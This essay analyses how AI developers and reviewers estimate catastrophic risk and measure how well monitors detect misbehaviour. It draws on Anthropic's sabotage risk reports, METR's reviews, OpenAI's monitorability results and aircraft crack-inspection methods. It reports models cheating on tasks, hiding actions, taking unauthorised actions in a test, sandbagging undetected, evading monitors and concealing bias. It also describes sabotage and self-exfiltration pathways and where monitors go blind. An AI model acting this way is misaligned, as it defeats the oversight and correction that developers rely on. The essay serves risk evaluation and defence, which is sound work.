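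Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, developers define tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. One example in the Code is under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out a model's full ability. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use up-to-date elicitation methods that lower the chance of both under-elicitation and sandbagging, and to try as hard as a realistic attacker would.

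The Code has no formula for the size of the margin. Suppose a developer's danger tier starts at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 45%. One team adds ten points for uncertainty, with no measurement to support that figure. It gets 55% and treats the model as below the tier. Another team has found that its methods recover only 70% of the performance that colleagues hid in locked models, so it divides 45% by 0.7, gets 64%, and treats the model as above the tier.

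A regulator could reasonably prefer this flexibility, since a fixed ten points might be excessive for one test and useless for another. But outsiders can't easily check a developer's choice, because developers report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and confidentiality rules protect what they submit.

Two of the Code's opening principles also bear on detection. Signatories recognise that precaution is important where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment. They also recognise that information about what led to a serious incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they learn of it, so they need to keep records beforehand. Good records allow retrospective searches like those that uncovered several of the 2026 incidents, but they don't catch a failure in progress.

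A numerical safety margin can be difficult to keep, as Anthropic found. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the model tested and the point at which a larger one might become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) still has a note from October 2024 on its policy page explaining that evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. The company could not confidently predict the buffer with the available techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

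According to the same note, some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, but a developer most needs a margin when its elicitation is weak, and both the margin and the elicitation fell short in this round of testing.

### Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's policy required a detailed case about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. By February 2026 the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore wrote the case anyway, which is the same kind of precaution as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule.

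Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation that uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The report excludes cases where people deliberately use the model to cause harm. It covers eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

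Anthropic focuses on what it calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many situations and try to hide. It makes four claims, which correspond closely to the terms in the Bayes calculation for a clean result. The last column gives the verdict in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | Role in the calculation | METR's verdict |
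|---|---|---|
| 1. Current training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals | Prior | Mostly agrees |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of them | Clean result | Agrees |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment | Detection rate | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on secret reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Chance of harm if the goals exist | Agrees |

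Anthropic does not think any of the first three claims is enough on its own, but it argues that together they make dangerous coherent goals very unlikely. It puts the overall risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

METR's doubt about the third claim could matter a great deal. Neither organisation gives a probability for it, so this example assumes that the prior chance of such goals is 5% and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers that chance to about 0.3% if the detection rate is 95%, but only to about 2.6%, almost ten times as high, if the detection rate is 50%.

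### Evidence that shares a weakness

Anthropic supports the first claim with three kinds of evidence that don't depend on the doubtful test. Earlier Claude models had been widely used without clear warning signs of coherent bad goals. The company's training tasks seemed too narrow to reward seeking power. Researchers who deliberately tried to make misaligned models found it hard to produce ones that were coherent or subtle.

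The first kind depends on detection too, because Anthropic would also have seen no warning signs if an earlier model had hidden its goals well. The company acknowledges that a model might avoid any noticeable misconduct for months after release, but thinks this is very unlikely to develop without some intermediate failure that reveals the risk. It also says the argument works only for a new model that resembles its predecessor. METR gave the resemblance less weight. It concluded from what it learned about changes in training and scale that Opus 4.5's good behaviour provided no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

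The evidence about training tasks came from another Claude model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave it information about each task and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how far the task might encourage seeking power or broad influence over the world. No task scored above 18. METR learned in private correspondence that the scoring had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check found nothing to suggest that these were worse than the others.

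A score of 18 is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same model would give a task that did reward power-seeking. Planting a few such tasks in the review would show this. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews and having people check the results, because one system may miss something important. It also suggested that a signal that can trigger misbehaviour in a model might also work on an AI monitor, which would then fail when the company needed it.

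METR's most concrete objections to the third claim came from misbehaviour already observed. It counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different equipment and checks for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a task is far less serious than sabotaging a company, but METR thought it suggested that the assessment might have missed worse conduct. Anthropic had also not specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so a reader can't tell which result would have changed the company's mind.

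METR nevertheless agreed with the overall rating, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence to consider, because real use tests a model in ways a laboratory can't. However, in March nobody yet knew that a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's systems in January. Although that was not the kind of catastrophe METR was assessing, it makes a few weeks without a known incident weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

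### What monitoring one session in ten can catch

Anthropic also relied on monitoring its own staff's use of Claude. METR reported that automatic monitoring covered 10% of the use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and recommended raising this to nearly 100%.

The value of the extra coverage depends on how many times a model would have to misbehave before doing serious damage. The table assumes that the monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the sessions it examines, that the company chooses those sessions at random, and that each attempt is independent.

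| Number of attempts | Chance of catching at least one, 10% coverage | Chance of catching at least one, full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 90% |
| 10 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 94% | nearly 100% |

Partial monitoring is thus fairly good at exposing a campaign of repeated acts but poor at catching a single one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already assessed the company's models of summer 2025. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to escape detection for a long time, and less about one-off actions.

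Even for a long campaign, the calculation is too optimistic if the monitor could miss every attempt for the same reason. If there is a 20% chance that it can't recognise this type of sabotage at all, the chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts falls from 94% to 75%, and no increase in coverage can raise it above 80%. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring and review processes with simulated attacks, which could reveal such a blind spot.

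### A survey in place of a test

METR's second major objection concerned what Opus 4.6 could do. As part of its fourth claim, Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably carry out long, complicated tasks alone. The main evidence for an upper limit on its abilities was an internal survey in which none of 16 staff thought better tools could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

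Of the 16, three had first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR also thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Either way, 0 out of 16 makes the staff look more united than they initially were. Their answers also aren't 16 independent measurements, since colleagues use the same model and talk to each other about it.

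The survey reappeared in a broader assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in a section on the automation of AI research. The report, from February, began a series that the company plans to update every three to six months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also notes that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, a possibility that the survey question does not cover.

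The survey had become so important because the usual tests no longer distinguished the best models. In August Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests could no longer measure further improvement.

### From "very low" to "low"

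Anthropic has rated the risk of misalignment five times in less than a year.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
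| August 2026 | Models up to mid-July, including an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic had seen a willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks in Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model than Opus 4.6. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic also disclosed that it had tested only one component of its monitoring system with simulated attacks. Even if that component caught nearly all of them, the test would provide little evidence about failures that never reached it.

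Anthropic (2026) called the risk "low" in the summary of its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, but "very low" in a later section. According to the document's change log, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, though the model had not changed. Until then, a reader could have spotted the contradiction but could not tell which label was right.

Anthropic moved the rating to "low" in its 14 August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentary on rud.is attributes the change mainly to the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during that test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised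 actions.

An outside evaluator discovered that incident. It shows that the model was more willing to take harmful risks than Anthropic had thought, which raises the estimated chance of misbehaviour. It also suggests that the tests before release were less sensitive than Anthropic had thought, which lowers the estimated detection rate.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews the argument claim by claim and concludes that the individual claims still support a very low risk from the pathways considered. By his account, Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased, and he agrees with that choice. He also notes that one of the later claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a person secretly corrupting a model's training, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so that claim would have kept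 the overall rating at "low" anyway.

Weak detection therefore contributed to the August change, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The incidents, the general uncertainty and the claim about engineered misalignment could each have justified the same label.

### A formula with words in it

The August report has a clearer structure than its predecessors. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For misalignment that arises by itself and acts through the eight pathways, it distinguishes three kinds and breaks the risk from each into three factors:

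risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

This risk model is cumulative in the plain sense that it adds the three results to get the total. Most of the factors are rated in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Expected harm | Prevention of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and present in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
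| Unknown and limited to particular contexts | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Detection affects the first and last factors. Anthropic thinks unknown misalignment is unlikely partly because its tests would probably have revealed it. It thinks safeguards would prevent much of the harm partly because its monitors would notice. Both judgements depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

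To see why that acknowledgement matters, suppose there is a 90% chance that the model can't undermine oversight, in which case the chance of unknown misalignment is 1% and 30% of the harm gets through. In the other 10% of cases, the model can undermine oversight, the chance of unknown misalignment is 5%, and 90% of the harm gets through.

| | Oversight works | Model can undermine oversight |
|---|---|---|
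| Probability of this case | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of unknown misalignment | 1% | 5% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 30% | 90% |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Weighting the products gives an average of 0.72%. An analyst who averaged each factor first would get 1.4% and 36%, which multiply to 0.50%. This figure is lower because it doesn't account for both factors being bad at the same time. More than 60% of the 0.72% comes from the unlikely second case, so the most useful evidence would be about whether that case is real.

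METR organised its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, around means, motive and opportunity. A capability test that misses an ability understates a model's means, an alignment test that misses a harmful goal understates its motive, and a weak monitor gives it more opportunity. If one model can defeat all three checks, an assessor can't treat them as independent.

Among his objections to Anthropic's reasoning, Mowshowitz finds it odd to expect safeguards to prevent harm from widespread misalignment that nobody knows about, because detection has already failed if the misalignment is still unknown. Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely", and limiting the model's access could still work without detection. But if an estimate of the chance of preventing harm relies on monitoring, it should be lower for failures that have already escaped every test.

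He also thinks evaluation awareness could undermine the alignment assessment considerably, rather than only partly, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. If so, a detection rate measured on ordinary misbehaviour would overstate how often dangerous misalignment is detected.

His remaining concern is the list of eight pathways. If a company designs its safeguards around eight scenarios and then shows that they handle those eight, it has learned little about a ninth. He compares the list to a test set that the developer has already seen. Similarly, METR's response to the February assessment recommended that Anthropic reserve some alignment tests and never use them to improve its models, so that good results on them would be stronger evidence.

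The report also lists shortcomings in Anthropic's practice. Training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring. In one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Mowshowitz credits the company for disclosing problems it could have kept private. Penalising every such admission would reward developers who publish less.

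### A safeguard that was not running

The August report also revised a past rating of the risk from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block such help, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed this gap when it assessed the risk in February, and in August it judged the earlier period less favourably.

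Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap probably created less danger than the number of conversations suggests. For a risk model, it matters mostly as an example of incomplete coverage. The filters could have had a 99% detection rate on test questions throughout those eleven months and still detected nothing in the contractors' conversations.

Companies can check whether a filter is running more easily than they can check whether a model has a hidden goal. They can send harmless marked messages through every route people use to reach the model and see whether the filter registers each one. This test does not measure how well the filter recognises dangerous requests, but it would show within a day that the filter was off.

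### When developers stop

A developer that can't detect a problem well enough may pause, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra in August 2026. Pausing reduces risk without requiring the developer to estimate the detection rate, because a system that isn't running can't misbehave.

The protection lasts only as long as the pause unless the developer changes something before restarting, and even then the change may not be enough. OpenAI's repairs in early July did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began four days after testing resumed.

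The decision to restart therefore needs its own test. Suppose a repair has a 50% chance of having failed, and the developer runs a check that never raises a false alarm. If the check detects 30% of remaining faults, a clean result lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 41%. If it detects 95%, the chance falls to about 5%. A company that restarts after the weaker check is only slightly safer, despite the working time it lost.

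In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Preparing one before training makes sense because several of the 2026 incidents happened before a model reached the public. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, from trials of the monitors, and from limits on what the new model can reach during training. The limits are probably the easiest to defend, because they depend least on how closely the new model resembles earlier ones.

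Declining to release a model is a more limited response. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but its staff use the model internally. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may consider it too dangerous to release, or that it may be too specialised. Withholding it from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it but does much less to prevent sabotage, because most of the sabotage pathways in Anthropic's analysis involve the work that models do inside an AI company.

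### Why the ratings are in words

Assessors have understandable reasons for using labels. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it could not predict the figure with confidence. In the Opus 4.6 report, it says it knows of no satisfactory precise definition of a "narrow" training task and presents the scores out of 100 only as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition. Mowshowitz accepts the August formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone would calculate the sum. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give precise-looking numbers more weight than they deserve.

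These are good arguments against publishing "0.7%" as the risk of catastrophe, but weaker ones against publishing figures that developers can measure, such as how many planted cases a monitor caught. Labels also hide disagreement. One reader may take "very low" to mean one chance in 100 and another one in 100,000, and both could agree with the report.

| | Detection rate | Dependence between safeguards | Can a reader recompute the rating? |
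|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Sets no minimum | Has no set method | No, because it has no formula for the margin |
| Anthropic, February (Opus 4.6) | Argued in words for the assessment as a whole | Discussed in part; METR adds shared weaknesses | No |
| Anthropic, August | Argued in words | Acknowledged through the claim about covert capabilities | The structure is clear, but the inputs are mostly words |

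Outside review partly makes up for this. METR saw the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, asked more than two dozen questions, and said the removed material had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. For the section on automated research, METR (2026) also published separate reviews of the original text and the expected revision, so readers can see what changed as a result of the exchange.

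The arrangement has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review, a power that METR wants to remove from future agreements. Some objections disappeared because of information that was not shared with readers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for choosing external reviewers and for their access, and it allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

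In a letter about the cybersecurity incidents, Members of Congress (2026) asked Anthropic to commit to publishing a complete timeline, the results of its follow-up experiments and METR's full findings. The timeline would let outsiders calculate detection delays.

A developer could keep its verbal rating and still let readers check the part about detection. It might state that its monitor examines 10% of sessions, that the monitor caught 36 of 40 planted cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, and that staff responded in time to 30 of those 36. It could add that it assumes a 20% chance that the monitor would miss the most serious kind of sabotage altogether. A reader who thinks 20% is too optimistic could then substitute 50% and see whether the developer's conclusion still holds.

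## Judging whether detection is improving

Suppose a developer reports that its monitor caught 36 of 40 planted cases last year and 39 of 40 this year. Even if the monitor had not changed, chance alone would put at least four of the five misses in last year's test about 18% of the time. The developer may also have spent the year adjusting the monitor until it caught those particular cases. An assessor needs better evidence than this before concluding that missing detection amplifies risk less than it did.

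### Weak and strong evidence

The table lists kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column gives one way each kind could appear even if detection had not improved.

| Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Better scores on known planted cases | The developer tuned the detector on those cases |
| Good results in blind tests on cases made by others | The planted cases are easier than real ones |
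| Detection of flaws that arose unplanned | The test includes only flaws that somebody has already found |
| Results that hold as models grow more capable | The next model works differently |
| Shorter detection delays | The slowest discoveries have not happened yet |
| More failures found by developers before outsiders find them | Developers record more trivial failures |

The later kinds of evidence are stronger because they depend on the whole detection system working. The monitor has to be running and covering the right sessions, and staff have to understand its alerts. In a laboratory test, the experimenters take care of most of this. But real failures are few and slow to come to light, so a large blind test may be better evidence than the detection delays from a handful of incidents.

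### How many cases a claim needs

If a detector misses 5% of cases, its chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. An evaluator who sees no misses in 59 planted cases can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. To support a miss rate below m, the number of cases n without a miss has to satisfy

(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

For small miss rates, n is roughly 3/m. A test can also allow a few misses if it includes more cases.

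| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of cases in advance and report every attempt. Otherwise, a developer whose detector catches only 90% of cases could run the 29-case test ten times and have a 38% chance of getting at least one perfect score to publish.

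These figures assume that every trial has the same chance of success. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* warns that this condition is essential, but AI tests often don't meet it. If 59 transcripts come from only ten trained models, and the detector tends to catch either all of a model's transcripts or none, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 59. Detecting ten out of ten supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

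Even a perfect score covers only flaws like those tested. Suppose the insurer's monitor catches all 59 planted flaws that the audit missed. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of harm over two years would be 0.036%. But if a fifth of real flaws are of an untested kind that the monitor cannot detect, the overall miss rate is 24% and the chance of harm is 0.17%, nearly five times as high. Planting another 240 flaws of the original kinds would not reveal that the monitor misses the untested kind.

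Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate sample. An evaluator needs about 300,000 harmless sessions with no flags to show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000. Harmless sessions are easy to collect, but someone has to verify that they are harmless.

Delays are harder to judge because assessors can't produce more incidents to measure. The four usable delays from 2026 average about three months. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the true mean could be anywhere from about six weeks to 11 months. Suppose the delays for four incidents next year average one month. Even with no real improvement, a fall at least that large would happen about 7% of the time. An assessor would need about a dozen incidents from each period for an observed halving of the average delay to be convincing.

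### How aircraft inspectors measure detection

Since the 1970s, aircraft engineers have measured how reliably inspectors find fatigue cracks. Inspectors look for these cracks without damaging the part, for instance by taking X-rays or applying a dye that seeps into them. They find large cracks more easily than small ones, so engineers plot the probability of detection against crack size instead of quoting one rate. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, from an online handbook on aircraft that can tolerate damage, explains that no practical crack size guarantees detection. The important measure is how large a flaw an inspector can miss in the field.

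One common curve is

POD(a) = a^k / (a^k + s^k)

Here a is the crack's size, s is the size that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply detection improves with crack size. The table uses s = 2 mm and k = 2.4.

| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 16% |
| 2 mm | 50% |
| 3 mm | 73% |
| 5 mm | 90% |
| 10 mm | 98% |

Engineers would call 5 mm the a90 size. They estimate the curve from a limited sample, so they often quote a larger figure, a90/95, the upper 95% confidence limit on a90.

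AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* notes that the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, while NASA has qualified contractors at a single crack size. In NASA's test, an inspector examines 29 cracks of the same nominal size, mixed with unflawed specimens, and has to find all 29. An inspector who finds only 90% of such cracks has a 4.7% chance of passing, so a pass shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. An inspector who finds 95% would still fail more than three times in four.

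NASA then uses the result cautiously. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers assume the largest crack most inspectors might miss is present in the worst place on the part, then calculate whether the part would survive. An AI developer could similarly assume that its model contains the worst flaw its tests might miss, and ask whether the remaining safeguards are enough. The developer's safety margin would then be based on measurement.

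NASA's guidebook also describes how to run a fair test. Inspectors don't know which specimens contain cracks, each inspector sees them in a different random order, and an independent observer watches. The guidebook recommends at least ten inspectors, because detection varies with the inspector as well as the crack. To map the whole curve, it suggests using cracks that range in size from those inspectors almost never find to those they nearly always find, and it cites advice that 30% to 50% of the results should be misses. Similarly, a test in which an AI monitor catches every planted flaw doesn't show where the monitor begins to fail.

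Even mature evidence about detection can be wrong. NASA based several of its detectable sizes on a 1973 study of 420 planted cracks. The study had no unflawed specimens, and its technicians had treated the metal with chemicals that made many of the cracks visible on close inspection, so they were easier to find than they should have been. Nobody revised the analysis for decades. When Parker and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray results in 2022, they found that a crack had to extend through 83% of the metal's thickness, not 70%, for most inspectors to detect it reliably. The 1973 figures were generally too optimistic, and the figure for dye inspection was an exception only because a square-root error had made it more cautious. Parker and colleagues know of no failure that resulted from these figures.

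Engineers have also tested inspection outside the laboratory. In the 1970s the US Air Force took cracked specimens to its own bases in a project called "Have Cracks, Will Travel". According to AFGROW, the project showed that inspection needed to improve. In *Airframe Inspection Reliability Using Field Inspection Data*, Heida and Grooteman combined maintenance records of real cracks in Dutch F-16 fighters with data on how fast cracks grow. An analyst can use the growth data to estimate how large a newly found crack was when earlier inspections missed it.

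### What could stand for flaw size

The ASTM *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* requires that engineers can measure a flaw's size accurately and that the chance of detecting the flaw depends on its size. No single property of an AI flaw clearly meets both conditions, but several might work for particular purposes.

Frequency is the easiest to measure. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 sessions and recognises 60% of the misbehaviour in them.

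| How often the model misbehaves | Chance that the auditor finds it |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 sessions | nearly 100% |
| Once in 1,000 | 45% |
| Once in 10,000 | 6% |

The AI equivalent of a90 here is misbehaviour in about one session in 260. If a developer published that figure, readers could judge whether misbehaviour rarer than that would be tolerable. However, a frequency doesn't help with a flaw that does all its damage in a single act.

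Another candidate is the amount of reasoning the misbehaviour requires. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has more text to check if the model has to plan at length. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models solving school mathematics problems often gave correct answers after invalid reasoning, and did so more often on harder problems. Nobody was monitoring these models or pressing them to hide anything. A difficult task might therefore expose more of a model's plan while making the written reasoning a less accurate account of it. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by planting misbehaviour that needs different amounts of reasoning and plotting the detection rate against the amount needed.

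The severity of the harm is a poor measure of a flaw's size, because an agent may be able to delete an important database with one short command. For a hidden capability, a better measure is the gap between the score a model shows and the score it could achieve. Evaluators could hide 5, 15 or 40 percentage points of a model's performance and see how large the gap has to be before auditors notice it. Even a small gap matters if it keeps the model's score just below a danger threshold.

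Unlike a crack, which inspection leaves unchanged, an AI flaw can appear differently after training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work in which models trained on documents that merely described a monitor learned to leave misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. Evaluators would therefore need to remeasure the detection curve whenever a change in training could affect the detector's input.

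### Comparing generations of models

Repeating the same test on successive models shows whether detection is keeping up. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI to measure monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn about a model's conduct from its reasoning. Some tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with a known set of possible solutions and check whether the monitor can see which one the model used. The rest check whether the monitor can identify a property of the outcome, such as a harmful action.

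The g-mean² score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

Outsiders can now run most of these tests because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the tests to DiffusionGemma, a model that generates text in blocks, and found it about as easy to monitor as the more conventional Gemma. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public test of outcomes, so that result doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught misbehaviour.

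A rising score might also mean that the evaluators used a better monitor. They should keep the monitor the same when comparing two models, but to estimate the risk from the latest model, they should test the monitor the developer will use.

Outside testing is also limited because developers may not show outsiders a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models. An independent auditor without special access therefore can't repeat OpenAI's tests on the text its monitors read.

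*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both measures. The Google DeepMind team cautioned that these measures describe a model's normal behaviour and don't replace tests on a model that is trying to evade a monitor.

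OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling the drop "substantial" and reports that it affected reasoning of most lengths. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

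The model's design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a technique in which some of the model's reasoning never appears in ordinary language. OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of the technique and that the original report had caused undue alarm.

Developers may be able to reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models easier to monitor on three benchmarks and largely restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to read. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, which should reduce the risk of teaching models to evade monitoring. The results are promising, but better benchmark scores are the weakest evidence in the ranking above. A developer that adopted the method would still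 need blind tests on its own most capable model.

Developers can also look for a decline during training instead of waiting for the finished model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) recorded g-mean² at successive stages of training for two models. A developer that did this routinely could see which training change made the reasoning harder to monitor in time to reverse it.

### More incidents or fewer warnings

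A company's count of recorded failures is roughly the number of real failures multiplied by the detection rate. If the count doubles, either number might have doubled.

| | First year | Second year, better detection | Second year, more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Detection rate on planted cases | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated real failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |

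The planted cases distinguish the two explanations if they resemble the real failures. The company also needs to divide the failure count by usage, since twice as many failures in four times as many sessions would be an improvement.

Risk managers use key risk indicators to measure danger and key control indicators to measure how well safeguards work. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that AI risk thresholds often rely on key risk indicators such as model evaluations. The incident count, a key risk indicator, is hard to interpret without the detection rate, a key control indicator. Touzet and colleagues' priorities for future work include risk models that update with both kinds of indicator.

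A fall in warnings is ambiguous in the same way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have caught less of its misbehaviour. The table shows how either could halve the flags, assuming that Sol misbehaved in 100 of every 10,000 tasks.

| | Sol | Astra, if conduct improved | Astra, if concealment improved |
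|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Missed | 10 | 5 | 55 |

Concealment could explain the whole fall only if the overall detection rate had halved. That seems unlikely if the monitor can see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI says its other alignment tests also favour Astra. So better conduct probably explains a good part of the fall. But Astra's reasoning also became less revealing, so some of the fall could come from missed cases, and the published totals don't show how much.

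An independent audit could help distinguish better conduct from better concealment. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and recognises any misbehaviour in them. The chance of finding at least one missed case is about 40% if conduct improved and over 99% if concealment improved, so finding none would be strong evidence of better conduct. The auditor should check changed files and network traffic as well as the model's reasoning, to avoid missing the same cases as the monitor.

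OpenAI could also test the monitor by planting misbehaviour among Astra's sessions. Out of 59 planted cases, the monitor would catch about 53 if its detection rate were still 90%, but only about 27 if the rate had fallen to 45%. Astra itself should produce some of the cases, under instructions to hide what it is doing, because an older model's misbehaviour might be easier to recognise.

Warnings can disappear while the problem remains, as in an experiment described by Smith and colleagues. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Someone counting mentions of nationality would have thought the bias had gone, but comparing loan decisions by nationality would have exposed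 it. It's unclear whether the model was deliberately deceiving the monitor, but comparing decisions works in either case.

OpenAI built a test based on a real failure, the Hugging Face incident, with tasks that are difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted limits. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol exceeded those limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging evidence about conduct. To measure detection, OpenAI would also have to run its monitor on the cases in which Sol exceeded the limits and count how many it caught.

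### A scorecard for late 2026

The scorecard applies the six criteria to the public evidence.

| Criterion | Misbehaviour | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better scores on known planted cases | Yes, for some probes and for monitorability training | In part; results vary with how researchers hid the ability |
| Blind tests on cases made by others | Yes, but with few models, and the clearest success involved overt sabotage | Yes, but auditors caught only one of two sandbagging models |
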